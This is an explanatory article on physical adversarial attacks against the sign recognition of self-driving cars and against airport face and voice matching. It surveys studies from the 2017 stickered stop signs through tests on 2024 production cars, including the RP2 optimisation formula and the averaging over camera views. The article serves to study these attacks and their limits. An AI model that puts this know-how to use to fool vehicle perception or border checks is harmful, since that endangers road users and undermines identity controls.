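# Physical adversarial attacks on self-driving cars and on airport face and voice recognition

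## What counts as a physical adversarial attack, and how do cars and checkpoints recognise things?

A physical adversarial attack is a deliberate change to something in the world, such as a road sign, a face or a voice, that makes a machine misinterpret what its camera or microphone picks up. The machine runs a trained model, a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules. An adversarial example is any input deliberately altered to make such a model give a wrong answer. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), a paper on traffic signs, separates digital attacks, which edit the image on its way into the model, from physical ones, which alter the scene that the sensor captures. An outsider can rarely edit a model's input directly in the real world, as *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) points out, but anybody can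 put something in front of a camera.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, stuck black and white stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it. A person would notice some graffiti and stop, but the researchers' sign-reading model classified the sign as "Speed Limit 45". They had trained the model for research, and no car on the road used it.

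An airport face gate photographs the traveller, converts that photograph and the passport picture into two lists of numbers, and computes how similar the lists are. If the similarity score reaches a fixed threshold, the gate opens. An impostor who can raise the score to that threshold can also get through, unless another check stops them.

### From pixels to a label

A digital image is a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel, for red, green and blue. A neural network processes these numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the result on. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, later ones to larger shapes. The last layer produces a score for each possible label. A final step rescales the scores to add up to one, and the network outputs the label with the highest score. To train the network,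 developers run labelled examples through it and adjust the weights until the errors shrink.

The main network that Eykholt and colleagues attacked chose among the 17 most common signs in an American dataset, and it labelled 91% of its test images correctly. The attack counts as a success whether the wrong answer wins by a lot or a little. When the camera viewed the stickered sign head-on from five feet away, Speed Limit 45 scored 0.64 and the runner-up, Lane Ends, scored 0.11. From the same distance at a 45-degree angle, Speed Limit 45 scored 0.37 and Stop, the correct answer, scored 0.31.

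Why should a few stickers matter so much? A made-up example with two features gives the idea. Suppose a program measures how red a sign is (A) and how well its lettering matches the word STOP (B), each from 0 to 1, and computes

score = 3A + 4B − 5.

A score above zero means "stop sign". The points where the score is exactly zero form a line called the decision boundary. A clean sign with A = 0.80 and B = 0.70 scores 2.4 + 2.8 − 5 = 0.2, so the program labels it correctly. Lowering A by 0.03 and B by 0.04, a shift of 0.05 in total distance, changes the score to 2.31 + 2.64 − 5 = −0.05 and flips the label. The direction of the shift matters as well as its size. Raising A by 0.04 and lowering B by 0.03 is also a shift of 0.05, but it leaves the score at exactly 0.2 because it runs parallel to the boundary.

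The effect grows with thousands of features. Imagine a score that adds up 3,000 pixel values, each with a weight of +1 or −1. Someone who knows the weights can move the score by 30 by shifting every pixel by 0.01 in the harmful direction. Shifts of the same size in random directions mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.5. Real networks are not linear, but they behave almost linearly over small changes, so anyone who has the weights can compute which direction lowers the correct score fastest. A computed change can therefore succeed where random dirt of the same extent does nothing. The arithmetic does not explain why networks put weight on such details. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), suggests that models may rely on features that do not line up with human perception.

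Changes to a digital file can be too small for a person to notice. A camera would also fail to pick up changes that small, so physical attacks need larger ones. These have to be confined to the object, such as a sign, because an attacker can't control the trees and buildings behind it.

A classifier is a network that gives one label to one picture. It can label a road sign only after the sign has been found and cropped out of the scene, and Eykholt and colleagues did the cropping by hand. A car needs a detector, a model that takes the whole scene and returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. Vassilev and colleagues explain that detectors are harder to attack because an attack has to produce the false answer in many candidate boxes of different scales at once.

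These differences affect what a success rate means. Eykholt and colleagues calculated theirs as a share of images. In the stationary test, they photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, up to 40 feet away. Their best sticker design produced the chosen wrong label in all of them, and a design that looked more like ordinary graffiti did so in 66.67%. For the moving test, they drove towards the sign at up to 20 miles an hour with a smartphone on the car, took every tenth frame and got the wrong label in 84.8% of the frames sampled. They counted a success only if the model read a clean sign correctly under matching conditions, which kept the model's ordinary mistakes from inflating the figure. When they replaced the careful hand-cropping with a partly random crop, the rate for the chosen label fell to 70% on average, although the model gave some wrong label 90% of the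 time.

None of these figures measures how often cars fail to stop. That would be system-level success, which depends on everything the vehicle does after the model's output. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work in which attacks caused over 70% misdetection but did not change what the whole driving system did.

### From a face or a voice to a score

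A sign classifier can choose from a fixed list of answers because the number of signs is limited, but a face recognition system can't have one answer per traveller, since most travellers were never in its training data. Its network instead learns to turn a photograph into a vector, a list of typically several hundred numbers, so that pictures of the same person give similar vectors and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones. The stored vector is called a template. Speaker recognition works in much the same way. Software cuts a recording into short slices and measures the energy at different frequencies, and a network condenses these measurements into one vector that should depend on who is talking and not on the words.

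A common way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity. If both have length one, it is enough to multiply them number by number and add the products. Take a toy system with three numbers per face:

- The passport picture gives (0.6, 0.8, 0).
- The traveller at the gate gives (0.8, 0.6, 0), so her score is 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96.
- A stranger gives (0, 0.6, 0.8) and scores 0 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.48.

With a threshold of 0.70, the gate accepts the traveller and refuses the stranger. Her score of 0.96 is not a 96% probability that she is the right person. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a guide to its face recognition tests, warns against reading scores as probabilities. Developers use different scales, some from 0 to 1 and others from 300 to 10,000.

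Setting the threshold means trading off two kinds of error. Suppose five comparisons of the same person score 0.91, 0.86, 0.78, 0.71 and 0.64, and five comparisons of different people score 0.70, 0.52, 0.41, 0.33 and 0.20.

| Threshold | Different people wrongly accepted | Same person wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.75 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The false match rate is the share of different-person comparisons that reach the threshold, and the false non-match rate is the share of same-person comparisons that fall below it, which are false rejections in single comparisons. No threshold gets all ten right here, because one pair of strangers scored higher than one genuine pair. Better models reduce this overlap between the scores of strangers and genuine pairs. In March 2026, Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*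 reported on an algorithm that ranked 112th on border photographs in a NIST test of more than 350 algorithms. At a false match rate of one in a million, its false non-match rate was 0.0108, or about 11 rejections in 1,000 same-person comparisons.

All this describes verification, in which the system compares a person with one claimed identity (1:1). Identification searches for the person in a gallery of many (1:N), and every extra entry is another chance of a false match. If the comparisons were independent and each had a false match rate of one in a million, a stranger checked against a gallery of 300 passengers would match somebody about three times in 10,000. NIST gives the example of aircraft boarding, where a stowaway who resembles any passenger in the gallery closely enough could travel without a ticket.

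The risk also differs between groups of people, even when the same threshold applies to everyone. In one NIST example, the false positive rate for East Asian women was about 200 times the rate for European women. Part of the gap arises because the gallery held more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, but that alone cannot explain a factor of 200.

NIST estimates the false match rate by comparing photographs of different people who are not trying to deceive anybody. The rate is therefore the chance that the system would accept a stranger showing his own face as the passport holder. A rate of one in a million doesn't apply to someone wearing a mask of the passport holder, so a very low rate doesn't by itself mean that the system is protected against fraud.

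### What the attacker wants and knows

The two basic kinds of attack on cars are hiding attacks, which stop the system from detecting a real object such as a stop sign or a pedestrian, and appearing attacks, which make it detect an object that is not there. The stickered stop sign of 2017 has elements of both. The model still detected a sign but labelled it as a speed limit, so a car relying on that label would have missed the stop sign and registered a speed limit that did not exist. This attack was targeted, meaning that it aimed for one particular wrong label, whereas an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label.

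With people, the aims are impersonation and evasion. An impersonator wants a score above the threshold against someone else's template, and an evader wants a score below it against his own. At a gate that compares a traveller with her own passport, evasion achieves little, since a low score keeps the gate shut. It matters in searches. NIST describes a person who applies for a visa under a new name after an earlier refusal and profits if the search fails to find the old record. (Vassilev and colleagues use "evasion" more broadly, for any adversarial example that someone feeds to a finished model.)

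The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the aim. In a white-box attack, the attacker can see the target model's internals, including its weights, and can compute the harmful direction as in the example above. In a black-box attack, the attacker can't see the internals and can at most submit inputs and look at the outputs. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods can succeed with fewer than 1,000 such queries. That many are easy to send to an online service with an open interface, but hard to make at a guarded gate, where the attacker would have to appear in person each time.

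An attacker without access to the target model can design the attack on a surrogate, a model trained for the same task, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. Attacks can transfer because models trained for the same task often learn similar decision boundaries, but transfer isn't guaranteed and depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the target. *The Outline of Deception* classifies transfer attacks as "gray-box" (partial knowledge), while Vassilev and colleagues classify them as black-box.

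Eykholt and colleagues worked in the white-box setting. They argued that an attacker could reverse engineer a close copy of a car's model, and that defenders should prepare for the strongest opponent. Both are fair reasons for the choice, but the 84.8% figure is not an estimate for a car whose model the attacker has never seen. They leave the black-box case as an open question.

### Computed patterns, imitations and plain damage

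An adversarial pattern works because it was computed against a particular model. It need not look like anything, and it may stop working if the model is retrained. Eykholt and colleagues print a photograph of a stop sign with real graffiti next to their own altered sign, and the two look alike but differ in their effect on the model. Random paint may well make a model fail, but it would be very unlikely to produce the same preselected label, out of 17, from every one of 15 camera positions.

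A presentation attack presents a biometric sensor with a false or altered trait, typically a copy of somebody else's, such as a photograph, mask or recording. The copy works because it resembles the real trait, so the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model. A more accurate matcher won't solve the problem by itself, because a good copy should match. The defence has to come from presentation attack detection, which consists of checks meant to distinguish a live, genuine trait from a false one.

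Vandalism and disguise involve neither computation nor resemblance. Paint over a sign, or a scarf over a face, removes information that any observer would need, including human drivers and officers. *SoK* (2026), an overview of attacks on vehicle perception, makes a related distinction for roads, between objects designed to fool the perception system and objects merely placed or moved to mislead it.

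Official definitions group attacks differently. The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), defines a presentation attack by its goal of interfering with the operation of a biometric system. It covers impostors, who want the system to take them for someone else, and concealers, who want to avoid being recognised. By this definition, a computed pattern worn on the face is a presentation attack, and so is a wig if the wearer means to defeat the camera. According to the standard, however, detection software cannot infer intent. The standard also excludes morphs, which are face images blended from two people so that both can match, because that fraud takes place at enrolment rather than at the sensor.

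Vassilev and colleagues list more than 80,000 attempts to fool ID.me in the second half of 2020 as real-world evasion attacks. The service verified faces remotely for American unemployment benefits, and people tried to fool it by wearing masks, using deepfakes or showing pictures and videos of others. In a later case, a man used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service. These are imitations and disguises, and nothing in the account suggests that anyone computed a pattern against ID.me's model. Although the cases are good evidence that criminals attack face recognition, they provide no evidence that criminals use adversarial patterns to do it.

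### From spam filters to printed signs

The first computed attacks were edits to digital files. In 2004 researchers showed that altered e-mails could get past simple spam filters, and in 2013 two groups, one led by Szegedy and the other by Biggio, independently found a way to compute adversarial examples for neural networks. Szegedy's group coined the term. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), Kurakin and colleagues made the first physical versions in 2016, using printed images that a model misread through a phone camera. In the same year Sharif and colleagues misled face recognition models with printed spectacle frames, under steady light and with little movement. In July 2017 Lu and colleagues argued that such attacks would fail as a moving car's distance and angle changed, but within months Athalye's group and the makers of the altered stop sign had produced examples that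 still worked under such changes. Lu and colleagues then tested the new signs on detectors instead of classifiers and reported that the detectors were not fooled, in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). A 2019 review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, still repeated this finding and added that cars more commonly use detectors. By then the finding held only for signs designed against classifiers, because the stop-sign group had reported an improved version that worked on a detector called YOLO, and another team had built ShapeShifter, an attack designed for detectors from the start.

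## How can a printed pattern still work when the camera moves?

A pattern computed for one digital image must still work on a car's sign-reading model after it is printed and filmed from the moving car. A printer can't reproduce every colour on a screen, and the colours it does print are slightly off. Sun and shade change them further, and the camera adds noise. As the car approaches, the sign gets larger in the picture and its angle shifts.

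The most obvious problem is that the camera loses fine detail as it moves away from the pattern. If the pattern is a fine chequerboard of black squares (0) and white squares (1), each square fills several camera pixels close up, so the camera records the pattern. From far enough away, one pixel covers several squares and records their average, 0.5, so the model receives plain grey.

### The objection of July 2017

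In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) used this sensitivity to distance to argue that physical attacks pose little threat. They altered photographs of stop signs with three standard methods, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. The prints were much smaller than real signs, so these distances were equivalent to a few metres on the road. At 0.5 metres, the detector YOLO found 65% of the clean prints but only 29% of those altered with one of the methods. At 1.5 metres, it found 28% of the clean prints and 27% of the altered ones, so the pattern had lost its effect.

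The comparison at 1.5 metres is weaker because the detector misses most clean signs at that distance, so an attack can't lower the detection rate much further. One coarser pattern, computed against a sign classifier, worked better from further away. At 1.5 metres it cut the recognition rate to 7%, compared with 30% for clean prints. Lu and colleagues concluded that each pattern works best at a particular distance and less well at others.

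They also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it in a Lincoln with a camera on the windscreen. In one run, the detector classified an altered sign as a sports ball in two frames and identified it correctly in all the others. They argued that a car that takes a majority vote over recent frames would still register the stop sign.

Lu and colleagues' argument was sound for the patterns they tested, which the standard methods had fitted to one picture at a time. They raised the question of how a pattern designed for many views would perform, but left it open. They also conceded that part of their attack on the detector was wasted on outputs unrelated to stop signs.

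### Designing for many views at once

To keep a printed pattern working as the camera moves, the designer includes the changing views in the calculation. The designer looks for the change that best fools the model on average over many pictures of the same object, rather than in a single picture. *DARTS* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018), a study of altered traffic signs, credits the idea to Athalye's group, which called it expectation over transformations. "Expectation" means an average.

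The method behind the stickered stop sign, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), is a version of this. Eykholt and colleagues look for the pattern δ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS(M·δ) + average over x of J( f(x + T(M·δ)), y* )

The symbols mean the following:

- x is one picture of the sign. The average runs over many of them, some of them real photographs from different distances and angles and in different light, others with artificial changes of cropping, brightness and position.
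- δ is the pattern, a list of changes to the pixel values.
- M is the mask, a grid of ones and zeros. Multiplying δ by M entry by entry erases every change outside the permitted area, so the pattern stays on the sign.
- T shifts, tilts and shrinks the pattern in the same way as the sign in picture x.
- f is the target model, and y* is the wrong label that the attacker wants.
- J is the loss, a number that is large when the model gives y* a low probability and close to zero when the model is nearly certain of y*.
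- ‖M·δ‖ measures the overall size of the change, and λ sets how heavily size counts against a pattern.
- NPS is the non-printability score, which penalises colours that a printer can't produce.

Sharif and colleagues introduced the non-printability score in their work on spectacle frames. For each colour in the pattern, the score multiplies together the differences between that colour and every printable colour, then adds up the results. Suppose a printer can produce only three greys, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. A pattern that uses only 0.5 scores 0.4 × 0 × 0.4 = 0. A pattern that uses only 0.7 scores 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.024, so minimising the score moves the pattern towards greys the printer can produce.

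A made-up example shows what the averaging does. Suppose a clean stop sign beats the wrong label by 2 points in every view, so that a pattern must shift the scores by more than 2 to succeed. The attacker can spend a fixed amount of change on fine detail or on coarse shapes, and these shift the scores as follows:

| Pattern | From 5 m | From 15 m | From 30 m | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fine detail | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
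| Half and half | 4 | 2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| All coarse shapes | 3 | 3 | 2.4 | 2.8 |

Choosing a pattern only for the 5-metre view favours fine detail, which scores highest there, with 5 points, but fails at 15 and 30 metres. Maximising the average across distances favours coarse shapes, which have less effect at 5 metres but score more than 2 points at every distance.

Averaging raw scores can still lead to the wrong choice. If fine detail shifted the score by 12 points at 5 metres, its average would rise to 4.3 and it would be chosen, although it would still fool the model in only one of the three views. The loss J largely prevents this. Once the model is nearly certain of the wrong label in one view, J is close to zero there, so shifting the score further barely lowers it. Improving the pattern for views in which the model still gives the right answer lowers the average loss more.

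The pattern may still fail in a view unlike those in the average. The sturdier pattern is also easier for people to see because its shapes are coarse.

### Posters and stickers on sign classifiers

Eykholt and colleagues either covered the whole face of the sign with a poster that looked like a faded stop sign, or put stickers on parts of a real one. They tested both methods on the American sign classifier described earlier. They also tested stickers on a second classifier, which they had trained on German signs with American stop signs added. That model labelled 95.7% of its test images correctly. The rates below are the shares of images or sampled video frames in which the model gave the wrong label the researchers had chosen.

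| Classifier | Alteration | Stationary images | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| American signs | Poster | 100% | 100% |
| American signs | Stickers, abstract design | 100% | 84.8% |
| German signs | Stickers, abstract design | 80% | 87.5% |

The posters did best, as expected, since their pattern could cover the entire surface. Moving the camera made less difference than Lu and colleagues had predicted, and the stickers for the second classifier did slightly better from the car than in the stationary test. That difference is weak evidence, because each drive-by test consisted of a couple of runs along a straight road.

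A subtler change, confined to the arrow on a right-turn sign, worked less well. The American classifier read the sign as a stop sign in 11 of 15 stationary images (73.33%), and its score for that label never exceeded 0.52. In the other four images, it chose another wrong label.

### Why the signs did not fool detectors

In October 2017, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* tested two publicly available detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the stop-sign group's own photographs and videos of the altered signs. It attributes the signs' failure to fool them mainly to the cropping in the original test. Cropping a sign neatly and resizing it to 32 by 32 pixels removes most of the effect of distance and slant before the image reaches the classifier. A detector's boxes are seldom that exact, so the pattern's position and size may vary from one box to the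 next. In some detectors, the sign's surroundings also influence the label.

The criticism was fair, and it fits the lower rate that the group itself got with partly random crops.

By December the doubters had fooled a detector themselves. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) made patterns by averaging over frames from 12 videos of a camera approaching stop signs. The patterns worked well when inserted digitally into new videos but less well in print. The researchers printed three altered signs, drove past them and ran Faster R-CNN on the recordings. It found the most heavily altered sign in 78 of 209 frames (37%) and a clean sign nearby in 151 of 205 (74%). The two milder patterns had no clear effect. The detector found one of those signs in 65% of frames, more often than the clean sign beside it (58%), though the clean signs were smaller and so harder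 to detect.

Patterns confined to a small part of the sign worked only occasionally, even as digital edits. Lu and colleagues took these results to mean that the search for boxes is a natural defence, because an attack has to change the sign so much.

They also tried removing fine detail from the images before detection. The detector then found all ten stop signs that carried tiny changes fitted to a single image. The filtering did little against the heavily altered printed sign, which the detector found in 72 or 85 of 209 frames, depending on the filter. This matches the toy example, since patterns that still work when the distance changes consist of coarse shapes, which a filter for fine detail leaves in place.

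### The stop sign that detectors missed

The stop-sign group, Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, also attacked object detectors. In *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks* (late December 2017), they reported that stickers on a real stop sign hid it from the YOLO detector until the camera was about three to four feet away, far too late for a car to react. They warned that this could cause a crash at an intersection.

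Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) reported the full results in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. They attacked YOLO v2, which divides a picture into 19 × 19 cells and proposes five boxes per cell, or 1,805 in total. YOLO v2 still detects the sign if even one box has a high enough score for "stop sign", so they used the highest stop-sign score in any box as the loss and tried to push it below the detection threshold.

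Their first attempts failed as soon as the sign moved to another part of the picture, so they placed and rotated the sign at random during the calculation. They also replaced the penalty on the size of the change with one on differences between neighbouring pixels, because speckled patterns lost their effect at a distance.

They filmed the signs for several seconds at a time, starting 30 feet away and ending when the sign left the picture. To test transfer, they ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN, which they had not used to design the pattern. The table gives the frames in which each detector failed to find the stop sign.

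| Detector | Alteration | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | Poster | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 156 of 215 (72.5%) |
| YOLO v2 | Stickers | 210 of 247 (85.0%) | 146 of 230 (63.5%) |
| Faster R-CNN | Poster | 189 of 220 (85.9%) | 84 of 209 (40.2%) |
| Faster R-CNN | Stickers | 146 of 248 (58.9%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

The outdoor column matters most for cars. Both alterations still hid the sign from the detector they were designed to fool in most frames, so a majority vote over the whole video would have missed it. Faster R-CNN, the unfamiliar detector, found the stickered sign outdoors in about 81% of frames and the poster in about 60%, so a majority vote would have registered both. On this evidence, Lu and colleagues were wrong about an attacker who knows the model, but their majority-vote defence held up outdoors against one who doesn't.

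The rates may also overstate the attack's success somewhat, because they count every frame without a detected stop sign, including any in which the detector would have missed a clean sign too. The earlier classifier tests corrected for such misses. The stickers also tended to fail when part of the sign moved out of view, taking some of the pattern with it.

Eykholt and colleagues also made an appearing attack, in which YOLO v2 detected stickers on a cupboard and an office wall as stop signs. The attack worked in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video, with the camera no more than ten feet away. They call these results preliminary.

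All of these are historical results on research models. YOLO v2 and Faster R-CNN were general-purpose detectors that anyone could download, and newer models have since replaced them. The 2018 detector tests involved no moving car, and in the drive-by tests a car only carried the camera. Eykholt and colleagues were more careful than the blog post, describing the effect on a complete driving system as an open question.

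### Logos that read as signs, and signs with two faces

Most earlier work started from a real traffic sign, but Sitawarin and colleagues asked whether an attacker could start from something else, such as a company logo or a blank disc. A sign classifier has to give every picture one of its labels, even a picture of a logo. This normally does little harm, because the label has a low score and changes from frame to frame, so the software can discard it. Averaging over views removes that safeguard by producing a logo that gets the same wrong label, with a high score, from many positions.

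The test used an automatic system that searched each frame for circles, cropped them out and classified them, whereas the earlier work had relied on cropping by hand. A car with a camera behind its windscreen drove towards printed signs at about 16 kilometres an hour, starting about 25 metres away. The system gave the wrong label the attacker had chosen in 92.82% of frames for altered traffic signs, 96.51% for the blank discs with added patterns and 52.50% for logos.

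Two features of the test raise these figures. The rates exclude frames in which the system found no sign, and the researchers printed only two examples of each kind, chosen because they had done well in simulation. The simulated success rate across all the altered traffic signs they had computed was 36.65%.

The difference is even larger for transfer to a second classifier. The best altered traffic sign fooled that classifier in 96.68% of video frames, but only 7.14% of altered signs transferred in the purely digital test. The low figure describes a typical pattern, while the high one describes what an attacker can achieve by trying many patterns and keeping the best. That attacker still needs a way to tell which pattern is best. The two classifiers were also trained on the same data, which makes transfer easier.

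DARTS also includes signs that show different pictures from different angles, like ridged postcards that change image when tilted. A driver's eyes and a car's camera are at different heights, so the driver could see a harmless sign while the camera captures a different one. The classifier correctly classifies the sign shown to the camera, which contains no adversarial pattern, so a more robust model would not help.

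The evidence for this attack is thin. The researchers stuck three such signs to an indoor surface and photographed them with a phone from three heights, 1.9 metres away. One sign showed "speed limit 60" from the highest position and "no passing" from the two lower ones, and the classifier identified each correctly. The researchers did not test these signs on a road, where both viewing angles change as the car approaches.

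### Less conspicuous patterns

By 2025 much of the research had turned to making the patterns less noticeable. *The Outline of Deception* describes patches that follow the edge of a traffic sign and leave the number or arrow in the middle untouched, since that is where drivers look. The method also penalises colours and textures that stand out from the sign. The researchers attacked four sign-reading networks, and their best success rate was 90%. They also checked printed samples from different distances and angles, but did not test a production car. They claim only that the printed patches kept some of their effect on other models.

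The same paper discusses attacks with projectors, lasers and other lights, which change how a sign looks without leaving anything on it. According to the paper, these attacks are hard to repeat on a large scale because they need special equipment and suitable lighting.

Text-to-image models, which produce pictures from a written description, can also help disguise a pattern. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an appearing attack called DiffSign that uses one. It aims to produce a picture that people see as an advertisement or graffiti but that a traffic sign recognition system classifies as a stop sign or speed limit. Older patterns of this kind looked like coloured noise, and they were tuned pixel by pixel to one model, so they worked poorly on others.

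An earlier method that used text-to-image models had the opposite weakness. Its pictures looked natural but often kept the word STOP or a readable number, and 68% of participants in a user study recognised them as traffic signs. A picture that people also read as a stop sign hardly counts as an attack on machine perception, so Ma and colleagues steered the image model away from such features.

They report an average success rate of 83.3% in physical tests across different distances, angles, lighting conditions and types of sign, about 3.6 times the rate of the earlier text-to-image method. They also found that generated pictures needed less averaging over transformations to become robust. In simulations of a whole driving system, the pictures triggered an unnecessary emergency stop every time, while the older attacks never did. They also tested their pictures on production cars, which the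 researchers behind the 2017 and 2018 stop signs had not done, and report a 97% success rate against the sign-recognition systems of two leading brands.

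## Do altered traffic signs fool the cars on sale?

Researchers who attack a downloaded detector can read its scores for every frame. A car on sale usually shows only a symbol on the dashboard, and its maker keeps the model secret. Researchers therefore test such a car as a black box, driving past an altered sign and watching what the car displays. They count signs or passes instead of frames, so their rates are not directly comparable with most of those for research models.

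### Claims from single cars

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at Harman International, a supplier of car electronics, claimed the first success against a commercial system. They adapted the method of Sitawarin and colleagues to speed limit signs, since most commercial systems of the time could read only those. They expected fewer than 5% of their designs to transfer to an unknown car, so they screened about 1,500 on a second research classifier and printed only a few of those that fooled it from more than 90% of camera positions.

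The researchers drove a car past the printed signs at 30 to 70 km/h on a test track in the Negev desert and recorded the system's output from the car's internal data network. About 40% of the signs fooled the system, and those signs did so on almost every lap. The signs had been chosen through a long selection process, so this figure is a poor guide to how well a typical design would work.

The answer also depends on what counts as being fooled. Sometimes the system froze for about a minute, and Morgulis and colleagues counted this as a successful attack. When the system showed nothing, they counted the attack as a failure, because they considered ignoring a manipulated sign a valid defence. In a test of attacks meant to hide signs, the same blank display would count as a success.

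A much simpler alteration, a strip of tape on a speed limit sign, became better known. McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes the security company's tests on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, which read speed limits with a camera from the supplier Mobileye. (ADAS stands for advanced driver-assistance systems.) Computer-designed stickers first made the camera read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. The team then removed stickers to see when the effect would stop, and it persisted with a single small strip of tape on the digit 3. McAfee's own laboratory classifier had still recognized signs that were partly covered or had stickers in random places, so in this respect the product was easier to fool than the research model.

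With one strip left, however, the alteration simply changed the shape of a digit and was hardly an adversarial pattern any more. Mobileye replied that such a change can fool human drivers too (Claims Journal, 2020). McAfee counters that many people who saw the sign did not realise anyone had altered it, but we can't infer from that which number they would have read while driving past.

The wrong speed limit could also reach the cruise control, because these cars let the driver use the detected limit as the set speed. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* reported that both cars sped up by 50 mph. In McAfee's own account, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, but the driver braked well before it got there. The effect seemed to occur only with the first version of the feature, and only when the driver double-tapped a lever to switch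 it on. A 2020 car with Mobileye's newest camera did not appear to misread the sign, although McAfee calls that test very limited. Steve Povolny of McAfee told Fortune (2020) that he thought it "quite improbable" that attackers would try this before cars were truly autonomous.

In *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022) returned to computed patterns and tested them on an unnamed new car from 2021. They designed the patterns on YOLO v5, a newer relative of the detector in the stop-sign studies. In road footage filmed from a vehicle at 20 to 30 km/h, their hiding attack made that detector miss the sign in 96.48% of frames, and their untargeted attack made it misread the sign in 90.48%. The car could read only speed limits, which it displayed after passing the sign. It showed "40" after a clean 40 km/h sign, but not after either altered sign.

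### Thirty combinations on a car-park roof

An attack that fools one car may not fool others. To see how widely such attacks work, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. The four come from a list of five models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson), but an agreement with the manufacturers keeps the researchers from revealing which is which, so they call the cars C1 to C4.

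Wang and colleagues tested hiding attacks because these take away the function the buyer paid for. They chose the three published methods that had already transferred between models in physical tests: RP2 from the stop-sign group, a 2019 method by Zhao and colleagues, and the method of Jia and colleagues. None of the three teams had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the methods with advice from those teams. On the models used in the original papers, the rebuilt attacks had success rates of 60.5% (published: 63.5%), 84.5% (published: 60.5%) and 98.7% (published: 98.8%). Poor reproduction is therefore unlikely to explain the later results.

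The researchers computed each pattern on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. C1 recognizes only stop signs, C3 and C4 recognize only speed limits, and C2 recognizes both, so there were five functions to attack. With three methods and two surrogates, that made 30 combinations. For each one, the researchers drove past the sign three times at 5 mph, starting about 50 metres away, on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons.

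They counted an attack as successful if the whole sign-recognition system failed to display the correct sign in time. A stop sign had to appear on the car's display before the car passed it, and a 25 mph sign had to appear as the car went by. With unaltered signs, every car showed the right symbol on every pass.

Two of the 30 combinations worked. RP2 patterns computed on Faster R-CNN hid the stop sign from C2 on all three passes, and so did Zhao's patterns computed on YOLO v5. Both methods failed on the same car when the researchers swapped the surrogates. The other 28 combinations never worked, including all ten that used the method of Jia and colleagues, who had reported success on their own car. Jia's team confirmed to Wang and colleagues that it had tried each attack on that car only once.

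The original papers had reported transfer rates of 18.9% for RP2, 46.1% for Zhao's method and 89.8% for Jia's, an average of 51.6%. Part of the drop to 6.67% comes from judging a car's whole approach to a sign instead of single frames. Even so, the published rates are a poor guide for an attacker choosing a method, since Jia's failed in every test and RP2, which had the lowest rate, fooled a car.

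The results are also more uneven than the 6.67% average over all four cars suggests. Two of six attacks worked against C2's stop-sign function, and both worked every time.

With only three passes per combination, an attack that works on 63% of passes would still fail all three about one time in 20, since 0.37³ is roughly 0.05. Zero successes for a single combination is weak evidence that the attack doesn't work there, but 84 failed passes out of 90 are strong evidence that these patterns usually don't work under these conditions. Wang and colleagues explain that 30 passes per combination would have taken at least ten hours for each car, and the daylight would have changed during that time.

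They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They count all sales of the five possible brands, including the one they did not test, and assume that one model can represent everything its brand sells. That assumption may not hold, since the attacks that worked on stop signs in C2 did not carry over to speed limit signs in the same car.

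Stored maps can't explain the failures, because the researchers put up the signs for the test and no map could have included them.

### Why one good look can be enough

Wang and colleagues found a possible reason in how the cars keep signs in memory. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign and waited for 20, 40 or 60 seconds. Then they drove past where the sign had been. C2, C3 and C4 behaved in every trial as if the sign were still there, while C1 never did.

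The researchers call this spatial memorisation, because the car stores the sign until it passes the sign's position, however long that takes. Ordinary tracking software, which follows an object from frame to frame, typically keeps a lost object in memory for at most three seconds. Storing a speed limit by position makes sense because the new limit applies only from the sign onwards, so the car needs the number when it gets there.

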